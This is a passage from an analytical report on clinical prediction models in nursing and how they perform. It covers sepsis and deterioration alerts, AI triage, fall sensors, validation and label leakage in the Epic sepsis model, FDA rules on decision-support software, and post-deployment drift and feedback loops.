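Two surveys of sepsis alerts allow a rough comparison. The first, summarised by Chen, a critical care doctor, covered a transparent rule that sent an alert when a patient met four or more published criteria. Each alert called a nurse, a doctor or other prescriber, and a rapid response coordinator to the bedside within 30 minutes, so even a 10-minute check by all three used 30 minutes of staff time. The staff judged about 80% of the patients stable both before and after the alert, and fewer than half of the staff found the alert helpful.

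The second survey asked nurses and providers (doctors and others who can prescribe) about alerts from a machine-learning model, and eventually covered 362 alerts. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, an interim report on 247 alerts, includes first replies from 132 nurses and 83 providers. Only 20% of the nurses had found anything new when they responded, 28% said the alert changed the patient's care, and 40% found it helpful. The corresponding figures for providers were 10%, 6% and 13%. Those who didn't find the alert helpful complained that it reacted to irrelevant findings or to abnormalities they already knew about.

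Staff were lukewarm about both the transparent rule and the learned model. They objected that the model gave them no new information, and knowing its formula would not change that. Staff can also like an opaque alert. In *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, 77% of 114 respondents had a positive or neutral view of COMPOSER's usefulness. That figure would be lower without the neutral answers, and only 34 of the respondents were registered nurses.

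Even if opacity slows nurses down, the delay would have to be large to outweigh a real gain in accuracy. On the invented ward, an opaque score with half the false alerts would send 61 alerts instead of the transparent score's 110. If each check takes 10 minutes with the transparent score, the opaque score would save nursing time overall unless its checks took more than 18 minutes each. Reading SHAP explanations for all 61 alerts would add only about 17 minutes in total, at 17 seconds each, as in the Italian experiment. An opaque score with as many false alerts as NEWS2 would offer no such saving, so any delay it caused would increase total nursing time.

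### Triage in the emergency department

The largest reported gain in efficiency comes from triage, where a nurse gives each arriving patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that predicts whether the patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or admission. It recommends a level within seconds and uses SHAP values to explain the recommendation in a sentence or two. The nurse can accept the recommendation or choose another level.

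Taylor, Chmura and colleagues evaluated this tool in *NEJM AI* in 2025, comparing 174,648 visits from the 180 days before and after its introduction at three emergency departments in one American health system. Nurses put 35.4% of patients in the two least urgent levels with the tool, up from 23.9%, which let more patients use fast-track areas that don't need a bed. The median visit fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool.

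The departments also handled 9.6% more visits, and Levin and colleagues report that they did so without more staff or space. If nursing hours stayed the same, nurses had about 9% less time for each visit. That is an efficiency gain only if patients did as well as before, and the economic analysis does not include patients' outcomes.

Levin and colleagues credit the tool with making room for all these extra visits, but the shorter stays can't explain all of them. If patients' stays are 5% shorter, a department can take about 5% more patients without becoming more crowded. The rest of the increase must have come from more crowding or some other change. The hospitals introduced the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still changing how many people came to emergency departments.

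The financial results depend even more on assumptions. Levin and colleagues estimate that the departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if staff costs stay fixed when more patients come, but by only $0.9 million if costs rise with every visit. They also model a department with no extra patients and assume that 5% shorter stays would let it cut overtime and agency work by 5%. This would save wages, but the hospital might not spend the savings on patients. Danaher, which funded the analysis, owns the firm that sells the tool, and two of the researchers work for a Danaher subsidiary and are entitled to royalties.

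A second use of prediction at triage is to reserve a ward bed early. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, asked 574 triage nurses at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York to say whether each patient would be admitted, and compared their answers with a model's over 46,912 visits:

| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% |
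| Sensitivity | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 52.2% | 60.6% |

In 1,000 visits, the model would correctly predict about 12 more admissions than the nurses and make about 26 fewer false predictions. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not help. With a stricter cut-off, the model alone was right 86.7% of the time and the combination 86.2%. The nurses are still needed, because the model's inputs included their triage notes and the urgency levels they had assigned.

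Nover and colleagues did not use the predictions to run the hospitals, so they could not measure any time saved. About two in five of the patients predicted to be admitted went home. If staff had reserved a bed for each, ward nurses would have prepared for patients who never came, while other patients waited for those beds. A Dutch-led team that introduced such a tool ran into practical obstacles. *Emergency AI faces workflow barriers* (2026) concludes from the team's experience that a prediction changes little until the hospital decides who should act on it and how.

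### Preventing falls

Fall sensors give seconds of warning rather than hours, so they depend even more on a nurse being free. Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Georgia, uses a system that scans the room with laser light (lidar) and recognises movements patients tend to make before getting out of bed. When Emory Healthcare (2025) announced the programme, which also includes nurses working by video, it expected bedside nurses to have more time with patients.

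In November 2026, Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* reported that Emory had extended the system to five more hospitals after a pilot unit recorded fewer falls and injuries. The founder of the sensor's manufacturer estimates that it gives 30 to 60 seconds' warning for some patients. On the Japanese wards, night-shift staffing works out to one nurse for about 11 patients, and a nurse helping one of them in the bathroom can't safely leave within a minute.

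The pilot had no comparison group, and falls on a single unit vary a lot by chance. At 5 falls per 1,000 patient-days, a 30-bed unit has about 14 in three months. Managers also tend to start a project when falls have been unusually common, so the number would often drop anyway. Kaiser Permanente's *Tuck-In Rounds introduced to reduce patient falls* describes a 75% drop in fall injuries on a unit that began extra evening rounds after noticing a rise. The rounds did not use AI. They may well have helped, but a drop of this size on one unit is weak evidence for any method, including Emory's.

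Studies with a comparison group are less encouraging. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* compared matched patients at a South Korean hospital before and after it installed AI video monitoring. Falls were less common afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. Older alarms, which sound when a patient leaves a bed or chair, have done worse. *De-Implementing Fall Prevention Alarms in Hospitals*, a description of an American research grant, cites strong evidence that they do not prevent falls in hospital, although more than a third of patients are monitored with them.

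One reason may be that nurses can't keep up with the alarms. The review *Nurse-led fall prevention programs in acute care settings* describes a British ward with pressure sensors where technical faults, short staffing and stress kept nurses from responding as intended, and the alarms wasted clinical time. A sensor that warns earlier and raises fewer false alarms could do better, but that needs a controlled test. Researchers in Sweden plan to follow several hospitals for 21 months after the hospitals introduce AI fall prevention. Their protocol, *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals*, compares falls with those a year earlier. The study will be larger than Emory's pilot but still not randomised.

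### Hours measured and hours assumed

Only the Japanese study reports nursing hours, and it did not involve a prediction model. The others measured alerts, visits, falls or opinions. The 10 minutes per alert, Emory's extra time at the bedside and the overtime that shorter emergency visits might save are all assumptions. The Danish figure for staff time freed by a shorter score is a projection.

To measure the hours, a hospital could have observers time a sample of alerts from arrival to the end of the visit, including the work that the nurse put off. It would also have to count the time that alerts save later. An emergency on a ward can occupy several nurses for an hour or more, and preventing one gives that time back. In symbols,

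net nursing hours = alerts × hours per check − emergencies prevented × hours each would have taken

Suppose that an emergency takes 6 nursing hours. The 110 alerts on the invented ward take about 18 hours, so they would have to prevent three emergencies to save as much time as they use. Suppose also that staff would otherwise have missed half of the 12 patients behind the true alerts, that they act on 80% of those, and that acting prevents an emergency in a quarter of cases. The alerts would then prevent 1.2 emergencies and save about 7 hours. The ward would still need 11 more hours of nursing time than it would without the alerts, or about 9 for each emergency prevented. A hospital could reasonably accept the extra work for the patients' sake, but it should add the hours to the ward's staffing instead of counting the system as a saving.

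## Validation before a model is used

A hospital can learn how many alerts a model will send, and how many of them will be false, before any nurse receives one. The table lists researchers' five main tests, each closer to everyday use than the one above it.

| Test | What researchers do | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out records | Score patients whom the developer kept out of training | A model that fits only its training patients | Habits peculiar to the developer's hospitals |
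| External validation | Score patients from places that supplied no training data | A model that works only where it was built | Problems at the next hospital |
| Local validation | Score the hospital's own past patients | An unsuitable alert threshold, or inputs that staff record differently | Failures of the live data feed |
| Silent trial | Score live patients and hide the result from staff | Late or missing data, and the number of alerts to expect | How staff would respond |
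| Trial of effects on care | Show the score for some patients or wards and compare outcomes | Alerts that nobody acts on, or that do harm | Rare harms, and results elsewhere or in later years |

Many tools are tested only on past records. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 evaluations of emergency department tools. Eight tested the tool live or prospectively, and seven used only past records.

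### Records kept back from training

A model with hundreds of decision trees can fit chance patterns in its training data that will never recur. Developers check for this by setting aside some of the records, often 30%, and testing the finished model on them.

A test on records set aside for that purpose is unreliable if information from them reaches the model during training. This is called data leakage, and it can happen by accident, for example when a developer fills in missing blood pressures with an average that includes the test patients. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) advises splitting the records before any such step and filling the gaps in each part separately. It also recommends splitting by date, which is closer to real use because a hospital applies a model to patients who arrive after it was trained.

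Even with a clean split, the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients, and the outcome is defined the same way for both groups. If that definition is poor, the model can pass the test and still be of little use.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at other hospitals

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression with a secret formula, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

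Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including only 843 of the 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. This gave it a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

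Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise. Billing codes also don't show when sepsis began, so they can't be used to tell a warning from a score that rose after the diagnosis.

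According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts, but the model would flag even fewer sepsis cases than the third it already flagged. The AUROC would not change.

A model's performance at one hospital is weak evidence of how it will perform at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across studies of the first version of the Epic sepsis model. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer,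 Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas. A hospital therefore needs to validate the model locally by running it on its own past patients.

### How a model can repeat what staff already suspect

A prediction model can look accurate because it picks up the suspicions of the people it is supposed to warn. With sepsis, this can happen in five steps:

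1. A nurse notices that a patient is hot and confused, and tells the doctor.
2. The doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood.
3. The order enters the record. The model has learned that patients with such orders often have sepsis, so the score rises.
4. An alert goes to the nurse who raised the concern.
5. Hours later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, and researchers count the alert as a correct early warning.

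Suppose doctors suspect sepsis in 80 of the 100 patients who have it and order cultures for those 80. A model that flags every patient with an order has a sensitivity of 80%, but it finds none of the 20 patients the doctors missed. This fault is called label leakage. Unlike data leakage, it can occur even when the test patients are separate from the training patients, because the model's flags still depend on what the doctors suspected.

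In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked for label leakage in the first Epic model. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and discarded predictions that came too late to be useful. They inferred that staff had recognised sepsis from orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps show whether the tissues are getting enough oxygen.

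| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than one picked at random. The cut-off matters so much because in 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

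Leakage explains only part of the drop, because there is also less information to predict from early in a stay. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so perhaps 0.06 of the Epic model's loss came from its reliance on doctors' and nurses' orders.

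The method may also have understated both models' performance. The researchers judged each stay by its highest score before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, while those without it stayed a median of 86 hours and so had far more chances to reach a high score. This could help explain how an AUROC can fall below 0.5, the value expected from random guessing.

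Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that the data encoded clinicians' suspicion "perhaps unintentionally", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. CONCERN encodes suspicion on purpose, so its alerts may inform a doctor of a problem the nurse already suspects. The fairest test would therefore discard predictions made after the alert's recipient began to suspect a problem. An order is a late sign of a nurse's suspicion, because the nurse often has to persuade a doctor to place it.

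### The second version of the Epic model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees instead of logistic regression, and each hospital system can train it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each health system so that the second version would flag 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

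| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases flagged | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The second version of Epic's sepsis model did better at every site than the first, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The second version's more complex trees are only one possible reason for the improvement, because Epic also changed the definition of sepsis used in training and let hospitals train the model locally.

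Even a model that performs well needs local validation, because a threshold that suits one site may not suit another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases it found at 14.

The last two rows of the table concern missing data. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour and had no blood count yet. A nurse would experience these patients as missed cases, and counting them that way lowers the model's sensitivity from 60% to the figures in the last row.

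*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of the second version covering 198,494 encounters at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but 68% of the patients had gone home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75, so a ward that relied on the overall figure would expect too much of the model.

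The results also depended on the definition of sepsis. The researchers tried three definitions, which gave between 2,366 and 5,832 cases. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21% of all encounters. Its positive predictive value was 11% under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train it, and 6% to 7% under the other two.

The second version seems to depend less on label leakage. At the four health systems, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no loss under Sepsis-3 when they stopped counting at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. The lactate result matters because lactate was the earliest sign of recognition in 47% of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied.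 The fall to 0.75 may partly reflect a change in which patients the researchers compared, since another measure of accuracy rose at the same time.

A sepsis alert can come before a patient meets the formal criteria and still be late. In the silent trial, the median alert came 3.4 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose to start antibiotics an average of 7 hours before that point. Eight cases are too few to establish that average, but a model trained to predict when patients meet the criteria may be predicting the wrong moment.

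### When treatment creates or hides the outcome

Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. Alerts from a model already in use can therefore help make its predictions appear correct. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the record will show a case of sepsis that the model predicted.

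Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, because their four health systems were using the second version during the test. The rate of sepsis did not change after the health systems switched it on, which suggests that the effect was small. A silent trial avoids the problem, since staff can't respond to an alert they never see. But neither design counts untreated patients with sepsis, who most need a warning.

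When the outcome is deterioration, successful treatment makes a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose 40 patients on a ward would deteriorate without extra care. Nurses notice 20 of them in time, and treatment prevents 15 from deteriorating, so the record shows 25 deteriorations. If a model flagged all 40 patients, researchers would count 15 of its alerts as false, although those patients had been in danger. A new model trained on the same records would classify patients like those 15 as safe, as happened with asthma patients in the pneumonia project.

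A silent trial doesn't solve this, because nurses still treat patients as usual. Clinicians could review a sample of the apparent false alarms and ask what staff did between the alert and the recovery. If most of those patients had needed urgent fluids or oxygen, the model would be better than its positive predictive value suggests. The review would depend on judgement, but it might at least show whether the problem is large.

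### A silent trial in children's intensive care

*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial that measured alerts as well as accuracy. P-WIN combines six boosted-tree models with 550 inputs to predict when a child in intensive care will deteriorate. The researchers ran it every 30 minutes at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia from January to April 2026 and allowed at most one alert per patient every 12 hours. Of the 1,005 patients, 62 had a total of 99 qualifying events, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned intubation (a breathing tube put in urgently).

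The researchers compared P-WIN with the hospital's existing rule-based tool, with the list of high-risk patients that staff drew up at a meeting every 12 hours, and with a version of P-WIN that had only 12 inputs.

| | P-WIN | P-WIN with 12 inputs | Existing tool | Staff meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events flagged 1 to 24 hours ahead | 73% | 69% | 39% | 23% |
| Alerts followed by an event | 4% | 4% | 3% | 10% |
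| Alerts per patient-day | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.12 | Not reported |

P-WIN flagged more events than the existing tool partly because it sent more alerts. With its threshold set to produce the same number of alerts as the existing tool, P-WIN still flagged 61% of the events, while the existing tool flagged 39%, so most of the lead remained.

Only one in 25 alerts preceded an event within the chosen period. If each check took 10 minutes, staff would need more than four hours of checking to find one such alert. The staff's own list was more than twice as precise, although it missed more events. The comparison is somewhat unfair to staff, because their list was also meant to cover other risks, such as a child struggling after a breathing tube is removed.

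The 73% may also overstate P-WIN's performance. Some children triggered an alert about every 12 hours for the three days before their first event. A patient who triggers alerts that often will always have one in the 24 hours before an event, whether or not anything has changed. For those children, the model identified that they were very ill but did not predict when they would get worse.

The live run also exposed faults that tests on old records can't reveal. Requests to the hospital's record system sometimes failed, and the software then used the most recent data it had saved. In 18 runs, the calculation took longer than the 30 minutes available. Tweedy and colleagues want to fix the failed requests before any clinician sees a score.

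The 12-input version performed about as well as the full model, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. The full model had ranked patients better on past records, but with only 99 events, the trial could have missed a modest advantage for it. A hospital that wanted all 550 inputs would still have to justify a far more complicated data feed for a gain this trial did not detect.

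### From accuracy to effects on care

Only a trial that measures effects on care can show whether nurses would act on the alerts and whether acting would help. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic responded to the 2024 study by pointing to hospitals that had published good results with the same model. Dutta and colleagues describe one of these hospitals, where the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after it introduced an alert based on the model's first version.

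That study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. As at RWJBarnabas, recording more mild cases as sepsis could have lowered the death rate without saving anyone. A randomised trial would avoid this problem if it counted deaths among all patients, including those without a sepsis diagnosis. Even after a good result, the model would need to be checked again later, because patients and hospital practice change after launch.

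### Searching for faults that nobody can read

If Epic had published the first model's coefficients, a statistician could have looked up how much an antibiotic order added to the score. Without them, Kamran and colleagues had to find the weakness by moving the cut-off across tens of thousands of hospital stays, and they could only suggest that the antibiotics input caused it. The more opaque a model is, the more of its faults testers have to find this way.

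Subgroup checks show whether a model performs worse for some groups of patients. P-WIN flagged 83% of events in White children and 57% of those in Black children. Tweedy and colleagues report no statistically significant difference and accept that the numbers were small, but a gap of 26 percentage points is too large to dismiss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, a trial needs roughly 290 events in each group. At the rate in Philadelphia, collecting them would take about a year and a half, even if events were split equally between the two groups.

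Testers can also change one part of a patient's record and see how the score changes. For example, they could add an antibiotic order or enter a temperature in the wrong units. A large jump after the antibiotic order would suggest label leakage. This method works well for checking existing suspicions, but it can't cover every unexpected combination of inputs. A model with 12 inputs has 66 pairs to test, while one with 550 has about 151,000.

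Missing data need a separate test because an empty field can affect the score. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model treated a missing oxygen entry as meaning that the patient was breathing room air. If a nurse had not yet charted that a patient was on oxygen, the patient could look healthier than they were. Testers can delete entries from old records, one type at a time, and count how many patients with sepsis drop below the threshold.

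A readable model needs these tests too, because people reading it may miss a fault. But its testers can start with whatever looks odd, while testers of an opaque model have to guess where to look. A developer who keeps the formula secret should at least let hospitals run the model on invented patients.

### Opacity in US device law

In the United States, some software escapes regulation as a medical device if clinicians can check the reasons for its advice. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its guidance sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

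1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, a condition set out in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).
2. It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
3. It supports the clinician's decision without driving it, in the wording of the CITI Program, a provider of research training.
4. It is meant to let the clinician "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes this condition in full.

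The law does not ban opaque models. A developer whose software fails the fourth condition can still sell it as a medical device, subject to the FDA's rules. The FDA has authorised at least one machine-learning tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore.

A program that adds up NEWS2 points easily meets the fourth condition. A secret formula or a model with hundreds of trees seems to fail it, unless a list of contributing factors counts as the basis for the recommendation. The condition concerns what the software is meant to do, so a developer could argue that such a list is enough, even if a nurse can't tell from it whether the prediction is right. In a National Law Review summary, the law firm Katten advises developers who want to avoid device regulation to invest in labelling and transparent screens. This gives them a reason to add explanations whether or not those explanations improve decisions.

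The FDA's latest guidance, dated 6 January 2026, replaces a 2022 version. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that under the new guidance the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. However, JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight, and an alert that sends a nurse to a deteriorating patient is probably time-critical.

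Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment and that the text never specifically mentions artificial intelligence. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made AI one of its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, so more guidance may follow.

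Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. P-WIN seems to be such a model, because the hospital that developed it also plans to use it.

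## Monitoring a model once it is in use

Tests before launch can only show that a model is accurate for the patients, records and care of that period. A later change in patients, records or practice that alters the model's performance is called drift. A hospital that notices drift has to find out what changed, because the right response depends on the cause. If patients have become older and sicker, analysts may need to retrain the model. If a laboratory has started reporting a blood test in different units, they need to repair the data feed rather than retrain the model, which would build the fault into it. If nurses have begun to prevent the events the model predicts, analysts may need to leave the model alone.

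### Changes in patients and records

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model eventually goes out of date, because populations age, treatments improve and hospitals change how they measure and record things. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that the performance of a risk score used across the US Veterans Health Administration drifted only slightly between 2016 and 2019, then suddenly during the pandemic. A yearly review would have been enough before the pandemic but much too slow during it.

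AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy, can stay stable even when drift has made a model's predicted risks wrong. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that predicts at triage which emergency patients the hospital will admit. Researchers trained it on records from 2016 and 2017 and ran it unchanged on records from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 afterwards, so it ranked patients slightly better than before. But the average error in its daily forecast of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

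A change in how a hospital records vital signs can look like a change in its patients' health. Suppose nurses used to enter a respiratory rate of 16 for most patients who looked comfortable, and the hospital then buys monitors that count every breath. The monitors show that some of these patients breathe 21 times a minute. They are no sicker, but NEWS2 now gives them 2 points, and any model that uses respiratory rate will rate them as higher risk. A nurse using NEWS2 could trace the extra alerts to the new monitors in minutes, but analysts working with a secret formula would have to compare every input with earlier months and guess which one caused the alerts.

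In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. Either can happen without the other. A winter with more elderly patients changes the data, but a good model may still predict accurately for them. A new treatment can make the model's predictions wrong even when its inputs look the same.

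### When success looks like failure

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would deteriorate without an alert. Another 20 patients would deteriorate without being flagged. Nurses respond to the alerts and prevent half of the 40 deteriorations:

| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged patients who do not | 60 | 80 |
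| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |

The model flags the same patients in both columns. Its measured performance is much worse in the second because the alerts prevented 20 patients from deteriorating. In simulations reported in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), a rise of 16 percentage points in the chance of treatment made observed sensitivity about 40% too low and observed positive predictive value about 65% too low.

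Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that clinicians may then lose trust in a model that was helping them.

A positive predictive value of 20% could also mean that the model has decayed. The number of missed patients helps to distinguish the two cases. If the model still flagged 100 patients but only 20 of them were truly in danger, it would miss 40 of the 60 patients who were going to deteriorate. When the alerts are working, it still misses only 20, as before. Analysts should therefore track missed cases per 1,000 patients rather than the share of deteriorations that the model misses. That share is misleading because it rises from 33% to 50% in the table even though the model misses no additional patients.

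This check relies on the assumption, which Ansari and colleagues also make, that the model affects care only through its alerts. That assumption is doubtful for a score that staff can see all day. A nurse who sees a green CONCERN icon may visit the patient less often, so the model itself could increase the number of missed cases.

### How retraining can undo the benefit

An analyst who sees the positive predictive value fall to 20% may decide to retrain the model on recent records. In those records, only 20 of every 100 patients with the warning signs deteriorated, so the retrained model gives such patients a risk of 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, they no longer trigger an alert. Nurses stop coming early, and the rate of deterioration returns to 40 in 100. The model's lower risk estimate was accurate only while nurses were responding to the warning signs. Retraining again later would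 restore the alerts, and the hospital could keep alternating between protecting these patients and overlooking them.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists this underestimation among the risks of models that influence what they predict. Developers in Scotland faced the problem with SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of emergency admission to hospital. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that general practitioners could already see scores from the third version, and might have acted on them, when the team built the fourth. The fourth version therefore risked being trained on records that reflected responses to the third.

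Ansari and colleagues warn that giving the model information about treatment can make the problem worse. Sicker patients get more treatment, so an ordinary prediction model tends to associate treatment with higher risk. It would then raise the predicted risk of patients whose risk the treatment had lowered. It is safer to retrain on patients whose care the alerts did not influence, although a hospital that has used a model for years may have few recent patients of this kind.

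*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that retraining a model too often can make it unstable, while retraining it too rarely lets its performance decay. In the simulation of emergency admissions, the average AUROC was 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months, so retraining more often did not improve performance.

### When harm looks like accuracy

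The opposite error is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to give it only to patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping.

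With some invented numbers for 200 patients, the results might be:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing, alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing, alive at six months | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model appears more accurate because the two groups now differ more. Staff who monitored only AUROC would conclude the launch had gone well.

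Retraining a model reinforces a self-fulfilling prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They die without ECMO, so the retrained model gives later patients like them a 0% chance. Better machines might have saved some of them, but nobody could learn this from the records. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem when doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because of a poor prognosis, since the patient's death appears to confirm the prognosis even if it was wrong.

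An early warning score usually brings extra care to patients at high risk, which makes a self-fulfilling prophecy less likely. One could still occur if the extra care did harm. For example, if a high score led doctors to give fluids to patients whose hearts could not cope with them, more of the flagged patients would deteriorate and the model would appear more accurate.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in a simple case, where all patients used to get the same care and the model divides them into two groups. A drop in AUROC is a sign of benefit on a ward that adds checks for high-risk patients, but a sign of harm on a ward that used to check everyone often and now checks low-risk patients less, because those patients have begun to deteriorate more. Interpreting the change therefore requires knowing how staff used the score.

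They also prove, under similar assumptions, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after launch is useless for treatment decisions. If 40 of 100 flagged patients deteriorated before the alerts and 40 still do, the response to the alerts made no difference. On a real ward, the figures could also match by coincidence, for example if patients became sicker while care improved. Even so, a contract that required a vendor to keep calibration constant among flagged patients would in effect require alerts that don't change outcomes.

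### Why CONCERN depends on charting habits

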